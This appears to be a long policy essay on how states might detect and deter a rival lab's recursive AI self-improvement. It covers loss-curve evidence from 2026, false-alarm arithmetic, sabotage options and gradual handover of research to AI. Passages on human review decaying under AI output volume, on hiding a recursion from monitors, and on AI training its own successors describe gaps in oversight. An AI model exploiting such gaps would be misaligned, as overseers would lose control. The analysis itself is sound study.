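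An emphasis on algorithms may understate the importance of data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. If the same is true at frontier labs, an automated lab would have to keep producing better data as well as better ideas.

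### Why training runs set a pace

Growth in the simple model is continuous, so an improvement made at noon helps with the research a minute later. In practice, some improvements have to wait for a new AI model. Ord calls the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time" and shows that capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time stays above some minimum, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite, however large the gain from each trip.

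Chan and colleagues report that frontier training runs can take three months or more. Suppose every improvement has to wait for the next model, and a new model arrives every three months. If chips are no constraint, a thousandfold gain then takes 18 months instead of 10 when r is 2, and 30 months instead of 19 when r is 1.2.

These longer times would help a rival less than they seem to. At r = 2, the fifth model would be about 140 times as efficient as the starting one, and the sixth about 2,800 times. A rival that inspected the project just before the sixth model arrived would badly underestimate how advanced the project would be a few days later.

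Labs can also avoid some of the waiting by improving a model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach a given level of capability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Long training runs therefore make a recursion lasting only days less likely, but they don't rule it out, because a lab might get most of its gains from a model it already has.

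### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that appeared to show a rapid acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means a better model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

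METR analysed the data two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), using results for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A fall of that size would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and takes about one year at the later rate.

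The change is large, and a government worried about recursion would be right to take notice. But loss measures a model's quality, which many things besides automated research can improve.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used a stock of computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. The writer does not claim that this is certainly true, but regards it as the explanation that others have to beat.

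Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits gw's account of a long delay. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of test data is small. A sevenfold increase is easier to produce when the earlier rate was close to zero, so the multiple is little evidence of how fast OpenAI would have moved without its earlier problems.

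Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that openly released models with the same loss still improve about half as fast as the best open models. A recursion that worked mainly through reinforcement learning might hardly appear in a record of loss.

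Anthropic published its own data on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The second curve makes it less likely that falling loss is unique to OpenAI, but it does not measure how much of the improvement came from AI researchers.

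Another possible explanation for the doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress is that it benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability index. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on this index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because they were not yet good enough.

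Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. It finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, when developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power to run their models, though one of its four measures showed none. METR, which had non-public evidence from inside Anthropic, judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent gain. That judgment deserves weight, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

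The evidence from 2026 makes fast progress more plausible. It also counts against the version of Mazarr's argument that expects the smoothest progress, since one important measure barely moved for three years and then changed quickly. But it does not establish that AI systems were designing their successors without people, and it cannot show whether each improvement made the next one easier. Pachocki's post suggests that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. If they do, repeated measurements under fixed conditions could show whether the pace keeps rising or settles at a new level.

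The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that AI research will be automated without a single recognisable event, and almost entirely out of public view. The record so far supports this. AI progress could accelerate for months without a state knowing whether the cause was a recursion, a better training method or a company recovering from its mistakes.

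### How the lead grows while a rival decides

A six-month lead under a steady tenfold speedup shows the cost of waiting. Each month, the leader makes ten months of ordinary progress and the follower makes one, so the gap grows by nine months. After m months of recursion it is

6 + 9m months of ordinary progress.

The leader is 15 months ahead after one month of recursion and 33 months ahead after three. By the sixth month, when the follower can start its own recursion, the lead reaches the 60 months calculated earlier. A rival that needs five months to respond would attack a project already 51 months ahead.

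Assuming a steady speedup leaves out the effect of r. Suppose instead that both sides have equal numbers of chips, neither can steal from the other, and the follower begins an identical recursion six months after the leader. If the first doubling takes three months, the two sides' relative efficiency would be as follows.

| r | Leader's advantage when the follower starts | Advantage when the leader completes ten doublings |
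|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.2 | 4.4 times | 23 times |
| 2 | 5.8 times | 390 times |

The leader's advantage is similar in both cases when the follower starts. At r = 0.7, the follower later almost catches up without attacking anyone, but at r = 2 the same head start becomes overwhelming within another four months. Whether a rival has reason to fear domination therefore depends on what happens after the recursion begins, which is what the rival would know least about. There could be reason to fear losing control of the AI even if r is not above 1, because a dangerous system could appear while progress was slowing.

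To stop a recursion, a state must detect it, decide to attack and carry out the attack before sabotage stops working. That point could come well before superintelligence arrives. No one has published measurements of how long each step takes, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose that detection takes three months, the decision one month and the attack one month, and that the leader could defend itself after five doublings.

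| r | Window if the first doubling takes three months | Window if it takes nine days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 months | 90 days |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 37 days |
| 2 | 8 months | 26 days |

A five-month response fits within every window in the middle column but none in the last, which assumes that full automation immediately makes research ten times faster. The size of this initial speedup matters as much as whether progress keeps accelerating. Davidson expects automation to make progress much faster even without an explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer already has enough chips to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. The leading companies employ thousands. If labour and chips matter equally, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 32 times faster before diminishing returns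 set in, but if they are strong complements, the speedup might be less than twofold.

Three months for detection may be optimistic. METR's investigation at Anthropic took several months, even with the company's cooperation. The break METR found in OpenAI's loss came in February, but the public didn't learn of it until November. A foreign intelligence service might have known sooner, but a nine-month delay alone would exceed the eight-month window at r = 2.

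States could shorten the other two stages by preparing in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military cyber units need little justification to develop attacks on datacenters ahead of time, so the attack might take only days. Leaders could also agree beforehand on how they would respond. But these preparations leave less time to check whether an alarm is false, and the events of 2026 show how easily an ordinary acceleration could cause a false alarm.

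A short window also leaves a state too little time to climb the escalation ladder step by step, as it could with a year. With 37 days, it would have to start with an attack likely to do serious damage, or act before the recursion began. A government that expects a fast takeoff would be safer with Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback, an earlier red line, though that would also cover more of the research that laboratories do for ordinary commercial reasons.

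## Whether rivals could see a recursion begin

The windows calculated above allowed three months for detection, which assumes that a rival would detect the recursion at all. Without agreed inspections, each state would have to rely on its own spying to discover that AI systems had taken over work people used to do in a rival's lab. The buildings, the chips and most of the staff might look the same as before.

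### What would change, and who could see it

| Possible sign | Who could see it | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New datacenters and power lines | Anyone with satellite images or planning records | More customers |
| A different pattern of power use | The operator, the power company or a spy | A new product, or a new model in training |
| Chips moved from customers to internal research | Company staff, a cloud provider or a spy | Preparation for the next release |
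| Less hiring of researchers | Staff, recruiters and competitors | Cost-cutting, or better AI assistants |
| Fewer published papers | Anyone | Commercial secrecy |
| Faster gains from one model to the next | Customers and independent testers | Better data, more chips, or recovery from earlier mistakes |
| Records of AI choosing and approving the experiments | Staff, whistleblowers and hackers | Few, if the records are genuine and complete |

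Only a company's records bear directly on whether people are still involved in its AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a 2026 report by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the think tank Institute for Progress, lists figures that would track automation inside a company. They include the share of computing power that goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review each type of task, and how far the company's internal models are ahead of those it sells. American law requires companies to disclose very little of this.

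A recursion would be hard to identify from a datacenter's power use, even though training and inference have different electrical patterns. Training usually draws more power, with large peaks as thousands of chips work in step, while inference draws less and more evenly. The AI researchers in a recursion would be trained models running inference, so a datacenter full of them would look much like one that served customers. Their experiments would look like training, which every developer does.

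A rival could also estimate the company's total computing power and subtract what its customers use. If it estimated the total at 1 million chips and customer use at 600,000, and each estimate could be off by 20 per cent, internal research could have between 80,000 and 720,000 chips. The rival could not tell whether the company was running a modest research programme or using most of its chips to build a successor.

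The other public signs are even weaker. A lab could keep its researchers on the payroll after they had stopped contributing much. A sudden end to publication would once have been a warning, but Fist and colleagues note that companies already publish far less than in 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail. The pace of improvement is hard to judge even with public test results. In August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had begun a faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup. A company in a recursion might also keep its best models to itself, so its public releases could slow.

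Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and want states to learn to distinguish destabilizing projects from datacenters that only serve consumers. That may be harder than distinguishing a weapons programme from a civilian one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost identical and closer inspection would expose commercial and military secrets. In a recursion, even the purpose might be civilian. A company could use the same model on the same chips both to answer customers and to design the model's successor.

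### Monitoring compute without permission

Fist and colleagues recommend that American intelligence agencies develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which would not need the other country's consent. The agencies would look for large concentrations of chips abroad and try to learn how their owners use them. They would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of where chips have been sold. Fist and colleagues base the proposal on the tracking of nuclear material, where national intelligence supports international inspectors.

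The recommendation is meant partly to help find undeclared datacenters, since agreed inspections would cover only those a country had declared. It is also meant to prepare for the possibility that Washington will want a deal before better verification technology is ready, in which case the US would depend heavily on its spies.

Under a separate recommendation, the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI would direct more of their intelligence collection at Chinese regulators, AI executives, lead researchers and laboratory computer systems to learn what happens inside laboratories. A joint organisation would give its analysts the raw intelligence so that they could warn senior officials of imminent danger.

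Rivals should be able to find the largest datacenters fairly easily, but working out what they do is harder. According to Fist and colleagues, early evidence suggests that identifying a datacenter's broad type of work may be trivial from readings such as power, temperature and chip use, provided the operator isn't trying to hide it. It is unclear whether the method would still work if the operator made training look like inference or tampered with the meters. A foreign agency would also have to obtain the readings. An infrared image from orbit can show that a building is hot, but not the rapid changes in power use that distinguish one kind of work from another.

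METR struggled to interpret the pace of research at Anthropic even with the company's help, and a foreign agency would usually have less information. Monitoring compute can probably narrow the list of places where a recursion could happen, but it is much less likely to show that one has begun.

### Arnold's critique

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, makes the fullest case against relying on observation in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He thinks observation could fail in two ways. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage it. Or American agencies might miss a powerful new model design and fail to respond to a real bid.

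Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. The most visible inputs to AI progress are computing power, chips and datacenters, but it also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

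Progress may also come too fast for spies to follow. A government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better evidence and risk acting too late, or attack and risk being wrong. Its rival knows this, and may strike first because it expects an attack. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side's suspicion gives the other a reason to hurry.

The third problem is the number of places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some spread over several sites, with more in allied countries. China may still have an easier task than the United States, because security at Western labs is lax and open societies are easier to spy on. Chinese firms must assist their government, which faces few limits on domestic surveillance. The main advantage for the United States is that leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly. Hendrycks and colleagues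 hope that AI-assisted verification will help once AI development becomes less centralized, but Arnold objects that the tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

Finally, the spying could itself cause a crisis. An agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, and the rival cannot know which the agent came for. Botched spying missions nearly led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War. A state might also spread false information, perhaps with the help of AI, to make its programme look less advanced.

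DeepSeek is good evidence that monitoring hardware is not enough. But officials only failed to anticipate that R1 would narrow a gap, which is a smaller failure than missing a recursion, and they found out because the company released the model. A lab that kept its results secret could have left them unaware for longer. The decentralization argument is weaker for recursion than for AI in general, because training each new generation would probably still require a very large site.

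Arnold concludes that deterrence could work if states tracked more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy, and set clear thresholds for action. But satellites cannot observe algorithms. Tracking them means getting inside the labs, which would require more of the espionage that Arnold considers destabilizing.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

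This is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the uncertainty. But a government can respond to an alarming report without sabotage, for example by spending more on its own research or tightening export controls. If the report is false, those responses waste money and damage relations, whereas a policy of sabotage leads to an attack. The reply succeeds only if governments would be about as ready to attack without the policy, and there is little sign of that so far.

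### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival lab has begun a recursion. Its monitoring raises an alarm in 90 per cent of real cases, and also in 10 per cent of cases where the lab is doing ordinary work. If p is the prior chance, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is true is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f] = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32 per cent.

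If an agency's monitoring is right nine times out of ten, and 50 of every 1,000 labs it checks have begun a recursion, it would catch 45 of those 50. But it would also raise false alarms about 95 of the other 950, so about two in three of its alarms would be false.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise the chance that an alarm is true from 32 to 83 per cent. A second alarm from an independent source with the original error rates would raise it to 81 per cent. Truly independent sources are hard to find, however. A popular new product could increase a company's power use, chip orders and datacenter construction all at once, so reports of all three might have the same innocent cause. A human source inside the lab would be more useful for checking satellite images than additional images would be.

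The result also depends on how suspicious the agency already was. If the prior chance is 20 per cent, the same alarm is 69 per cent likely to be true. Companies' own announcements raise the prior. Fist and colleagues cite OpenAI's aim of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. They also cite a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for the ability to pace automated AI development. A foreign analyst has to decide how much of this is information and how much is ambition or salesmanship. Mueller warns that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions.

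Monitoring also creates many chances for error. An agency that assesses a rival once a month, with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate each time, has a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the rival never begins a recursion. If two countries watch each other this way and neither begins one, the chance that at least one gets a false alarm is 92 per cent. These figures assume that each month's errors are independent. In practice, one misreading might persist for months, so there would be fewer separate false alarms, but each would be harder to dispel.

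### How sure a government should be before it acts

A 32 per cent chance of a recursion is too high to ignore but may not justify an attack. A more severe response makes sense only if the extra loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the recursion is real, is greater than the extra loss it would cause. The table uses invented figures, with the loss from an unopposed recursion set at 100.

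| Response | Cost, including the risk of war | Loss averted if the recursion is real | Chance of recursion needed to prefer it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer surveillance | 0.5 | 10 | 5% (compared with doing nothing) |
| Private warning and a demand for an explanation | 2 | 20 | 15% |
| Covert sabotage | 12 | 45 | 40% |
| Open cyberattack | 30 | 70 | 72% |
| Missile strikes on datacenters | 70 | 80 | Never |

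At 32 per cent, the private warning is the best response, with an expected net gain of 4.4. Covert sabotage has an expected net gain of about 2.4, which is still better than doing nothing, so a government that compared sabotage only with inaction would attack when it should have asked for an explanation. With these figures, missile strikes are never the best choice, because they have much greater downsides than an open cyberattack and avert little more.

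If the recursion moved so quickly that surveillance and a warning would each avert a loss of only 5, covert sabotage would become the best response at the same 32 per cent. A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has reason to attack on evidence that would otherwise justify only asking a question.

In the earlier bargaining model, the threshold for attack was one in six for a large shift in power and one in three for a smaller one. An alarm that is 32 per cent likely to be true is well above the first threshold and just below the second, so the decision to attack would depend on a guess about how much power a recursion brings.

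### How the threat changes the evidence

A lab that has begun a recursion has reason to hide it from a government that might attack. A lab doing ordinary research may also want to hide its work, since a government could attack it by mistake. Mueller lists concealment as one of the defences.

Mazarr, who opposes MAIM, advises the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure while seeking the "maximum possible knowledge" of China's programme. Either step makes sense for one country alone, but if both countries follow this advice, each will find the other's programme harder to monitor. Mazarr would offset this with public assurances and some transparency.

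Fist and colleagues likewise want American agencies to help AI companies catch industrial spies and mislead them. Preventing theft is a reasonable aim, but any false records planted for spies might also mislead a Chinese analyst trying to find out whether an American lab had begun a recursion.

Suppose that, in the worked example, concealment cuts the detection rate from 90 to 60 per cent. The agency would then miss 20 real recursions in 1,000 cases instead of 5, and only 24 per cent of alarms would be true. If ordinary labs also scatter their work and restrict access, they will look more suspicious. If that doubled the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent, only 14 per cent of alarms would be true. Governments would then have less reason to trust an alarm or to feel safe without one.

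Spying also becomes harder to tolerate, because an intruder who can read a lab's records may be able to corrupt its training runs. A company that finds foreign software in its systems cannot easily tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. If the company removes it, the foreign agency can no longer monitor the lab, perhaps when it is most worried, and may mistake routine security work for the start of a secret project.

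A rival learns little from a lab's secrecy, because even a lab that is not starting a recursion has trade secrets to protect, and its government has military ones. A state that is not starting one would still benefit from proving it, and the threat of sabotage increases that benefit. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this when they describe deterrence as a path towards transparency. Inspections that both sides had agreed to might protect trade and military secrets, but spying does not.

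In their RAND commentary, which Mazarr quotes, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn that because nobody would know when a rival's AI had become critically dangerous, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This warning fits the arithmetic above if governments treat an alarm as grounds for attack, but it is too pessimistic if they treat a first alarm as a reason to look harder and ask questions, which is the purpose of the early steps of an escalation ladder.

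### Ambiguity and capability

Sarah Kreps, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that uncertainty about AI causes more instability than AI's power does. The most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states know that a transformative technology is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Kreps draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe because they cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. The United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could create even more uncertainty, since there are no missiles to count and private companies set much of the pace.

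Kreps concludes that moving to AGI quickly and openly could be safer than a long, secretive approach. Governments would follow one another's progress through published tests, the scale of training and signs of energy use. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

The diagnosis is partly right, since two governments that could see each other's labs clearly would have no false alarms to act on. But the uncertainty is dangerous because of what a recursion might make possible. Governments tolerate a great deal of uncertainty about technologies they don't fear. Capability and ambiguity make each other more dangerous, because a state that fears a larger shift in power will attack on weaker evidence.

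The remedy is harder to accept because it assumes a moderate level of transparency, which rivals lack. Kreps concedes that a state could lose out if it opens up while its rival stays secret. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that haste leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. During a recursion, haste would also leave less time to check an alarm.

Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If companies automate their research by 2028, as some intend, the ambiguous period could be short without any deliberate acceleration. Even a short period would still be likely to produce false alarms. An agency that made one assessment a month, with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, would have an 85 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 18 months.

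## Approaching the line in small steps

The red line could fail even if each government could see everything in the other's laboratories, including who chose each experiment. AI could take over a rival's research gradually, over years, without any single change being large enough to justify an attack.

### Salami tactics

Strategists call this kind of advance "salami tactics" because the challenger takes one thin slice at a time. Thomas Schelling says in *The Art of Commitment* that a child must have invented them. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades back and forth, a little deeper each time. Soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

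The tactic works because every commitment has some threshold below which nobody enforces it. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A challenger can therefore commit a small violation, call it a mistake if anyone resists, and treat it as a precedent if nobody does. Schelling thought this was easiest where only "a continuous gradation of activity" separates a minor offence from a major one.

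Each slice is usually a fait accompli, which Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines as a limited gain taken without permission, in the hope that the other side will give way instead of escalating. For example, a robber might grab a wallet and bet that the owner won't fight to get it back. Altman counts 36 island seizures since 1918, and only the one in the Falklands provoked a war.

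States are more likely to approach a red line in small steps when the line is vague. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that red lines are especially vulnerable if they have any of four weaknesses, all of them kinds of gray area. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. A red line at intelligence recursion also has gray areas, such as a lab that keeps one person to approve its training runs.

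Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, identifies five conditions that make the method attractive:

- retaliation would be costly for the rival;
- retaliation probably would not reverse the gain;
- the step itself is cheap;
- the challenger can calm the rival's fear of further steps;
- the challenger expects the first gain to lead to others.

Automating AI research meets most of these conditions. Sabotaging a nuclear-armed state is dangerous, a lab cannot unlearn a method, and automation may pay for itself commercially. It may not meet the fourth condition, because AI companies keep announcing that they intend to go further.

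Research automation also differs from a land grab in ways that make it harder to oppose. A land grab takes something from its victim on a particular day and on someone's orders, whereas a lab automates its own work on its own premises, often without considering foreign rivals. Iran's stepwise enrichment of uranium is a closer parallel because it also took place within the country's own borders.

### From writing code to training successors

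A lab could hand over its research to AI in roughly five steps. The AI would first write code, then run experiments, choose which experiments to run, direct whole projects, and finally train its own successors. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described in unusual detail how far one leading company had gone.

| Step | Evidence from Anthropic, spring 2026 | What people still did |
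|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of merged code | Set goals and reviewed the work |
| Running experiments | Claude made a small model's training code about 52 times faster | Fixed the goal and the measure of success |
| Choosing experiments | Claude agents designed every experiment in one safety project | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric |
| Directing whole projects | Claude often suggested a better next step when a researcher had gone astray | Decided which problems mattered and which results to trust |
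| Training successors | None: "We are not there yet" | Directed the development of new models |

The evidence is strongest for running experiments. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up some training code without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models matters more than the 52-fold figure.

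Anthropic's evidence on AI choosing experiments comes mainly from one project, in which its agents investigated whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The project did transfer judgement from people to AI, but the problem had a clear score, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

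The evidence that models can direct projects is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's answer better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. Good research direction also depends on moments when the researcher chose well, and in a separate set of 127 of these, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

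By mid-2026, Anthropic had largely automated writing code and running well-specified experiments, and had begun to let AI choose experiments. OpenAI has published less about its position. The employee's description of AI running experiments under human direction in September suggests that OpenAI had at least reached the second step. OpenAI aims to build a true automated researcher by March 2028, and Zhipu hopes for a "fully self-training" model, but these goals do not show how much work people have already handed over to AI.

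The steps also overlap. A lab might let AI direct a minor project from start to finish while people choose every experiment for its most important model. Even an observer with complete access could therefore disagree with the lab about which step it had reached.

### Why the share of code misleads

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. This figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what to build, so it doesn't mean that the company was four-fifths of the way to autonomous research. If a researcher specifies a new training method in one sentence and Claude writes 10,000 lines of code to implement it, the researcher has still made the most important decision.

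The share can also rise without people doing any less. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the remaining 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged per day in 2024. People were probably writing much less than this, because the remainder includes automatically generated code and work by Claude that the company's tracking missed. Claude also wrote some code for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-postponed repairs.

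Once AI writes nearly all of a lab's code, say 99 per cent, that share can hardly change, so it can't be used to tell whether people make all the decisions or none.

How often people intervene is a better measure. Anthropic says its staff have had to correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though Claude again judged the results. Fewer corrections could mean that the work has improved or that people are checking it less carefully, and a rival government would see these two explanations very differently.

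### When would a rival strike?

Suppose a lab removes a tenth of the remaining human work from its research each quarter. After n quarters, 0.9ⁿ of the original human work remains. This share never reaches zero, so the research never becomes fully autonomous in the literal sense. If human work is the only thing limiting the research, after n quarters it moves 1/0.9ⁿ times as fast as it did at the start.

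| Quarter | Human work left | Human work removed that quarter | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 points | 1.1 times |
| 7 | 48% | 5.3 points | 2.1 times |
| 16 | 19% | 2.1 points | 5.4 times |
| 22 | 10% | 1.1 points | 10 times |
| 31 | 4% | 0.4 points | 26 times |

The lab passes Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace in quarter 7, OpenAI's fivefold speedup in quarter 16, and the tenfold speedup imagined in *Superintelligence Strategy* in quarter 22. Yet its pace rises by the same 11 per cent every quarter, and each quarter it removes less human work than it did the quarter before.

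Maass gives a rule for when a rival will let a step pass. Let r be the cost of retaliating, v the chance that retaliation reverses the gain, i the rival's loss from this step, and x the further losses it expects if it gives way. The rival accepts the step if

r > v(i + x).

To apply the rule, suppose that the rival loses 10 units each time the lab adds another multiple of its original pace. Attempting sabotage loses the rival 12 units and has an even chance of success. A rival that considered only the latest step would attack once its loss from that step exceeded 24 units, which first happens in quarter 31. By then, nearly eight years would have passed and research would be running at 26 times its original pace. The latest step would have removed 0.4 per cent of the original human work. The lab's government could fairly ask why this cut was intolerable when the rival had accepted thirty larger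 ones.

A rival that looked ahead would have reason to attack much sooner. In quarter 7, it would only need to expect the trend to continue for seven more quarters, and even in quarter 1, expecting three years of the same trend would be enough. But it would then be attacking because of a forecast, and it could have made nearly the same forecast a quarter earlier.

The rival could also wait. By delaying an attack from quarter 7 to quarter 8, it would lose about two units at most, far less than the 12 it would lose by carrying out the sabotage, and it would have three more months to negotiate. The same would be true in the next quarter and the one after. Waiting stops making sense when sabotage is about to become much less effective, perhaps because the lab will soon have a model that can do the research alone. A patient rival would therefore probably strike late, because it thought its opportunity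 was closing. It could justify the timing by its declining ability to intervene, though it could hardly cite anything the lab had done that quarter.

Real progress is less regular than this, which could help the rival. Anthropic's code output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when its models could work alone for longer. A government could choose a jump like that as its occasion to attack, but the jumps so far came from tools that helped engineers with their ordinary work and would have been poor grounds for an attack. Abecassis of MIRI expects the speedup researchers get from AI to keep growing smoothly.

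The builder could also wrongly assume that rivals will accept the next step because they tolerated the earlier ones. Schelling notes that the Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba step by step until the United States would accept no more. The Dickey Center at Dartmouth, summarising Altman's newer study of 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, reports that miscalculated faits accomplis have sparked many wars since 1945. Salami tactics can therefore make a red line useless for years and still end in the attack it was supposed to prevent.

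### Possible remedies

One remedy is for states to forbid something that either happens or does not, such as a large training run that no person has approved. Schelling explained the appeal of such lines in a passage on nuclear weapons, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. He argued that if a country may use ten weapons, it is hard to say why it may not use eleven, whereas a ban on using any has "a simplicity, a kind of virginity". A missing approval would be similarly hard to excuse.

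But human approval can gradually lose its value. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now also has Claude check every proposed change. A person who reviews 16 proposals in an eight-hour day can spend half an hour on each. With eight times as many proposals, that falls to less than four minutes. The lab would still be following its approval rule, but the reviewer would only have time to glance at each proposal.

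Altman thinks the best tool against a fait accompli is often a tripwire, such as the Western troops in Cold War Berlin. The troops could not have held the city, but the Soviet Union would have had to attack them to seize it. A foreign inspector who had to countersign each large training run might serve the same purpose, because expelling the inspector would be sudden and obvious. But neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to admit such an inspector soon, and Altman warns that placing a tripwire can itself be provocative.

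Computing power used for automated research would be easier to measure than the quality of someone's judgement, so states might set a numerical limit on it, such as allowing a lab to use 10,000 chips for experiments that AI designs and runs. The number would be arbitrary, so a request for 11,000 would be hard to refuse. The limit would also weaken as software improved. If its efficiency doubled every three months, the same chips could do 16 times as much AI research after a year. States would also have to agree on how to count an experiment when a person had the idea and AI did the rest. Limits on all chips or datacenters would avoid this problem.

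Progress would be just as gradual if the line were drawn earlier, at a capability, but hesitation would do less harm. In the worked example, a rival that hesitated for a year after the lab doubled its pace would face research at 3.2 times the original speed, compared with more than 15 times if it hesitated for a year after the tenfold mark. But a ban on, for example, AI that beats a skilled person at speeding up training code would be broken on the day it took effect, and a state that did not respond would make its next threat less credible.

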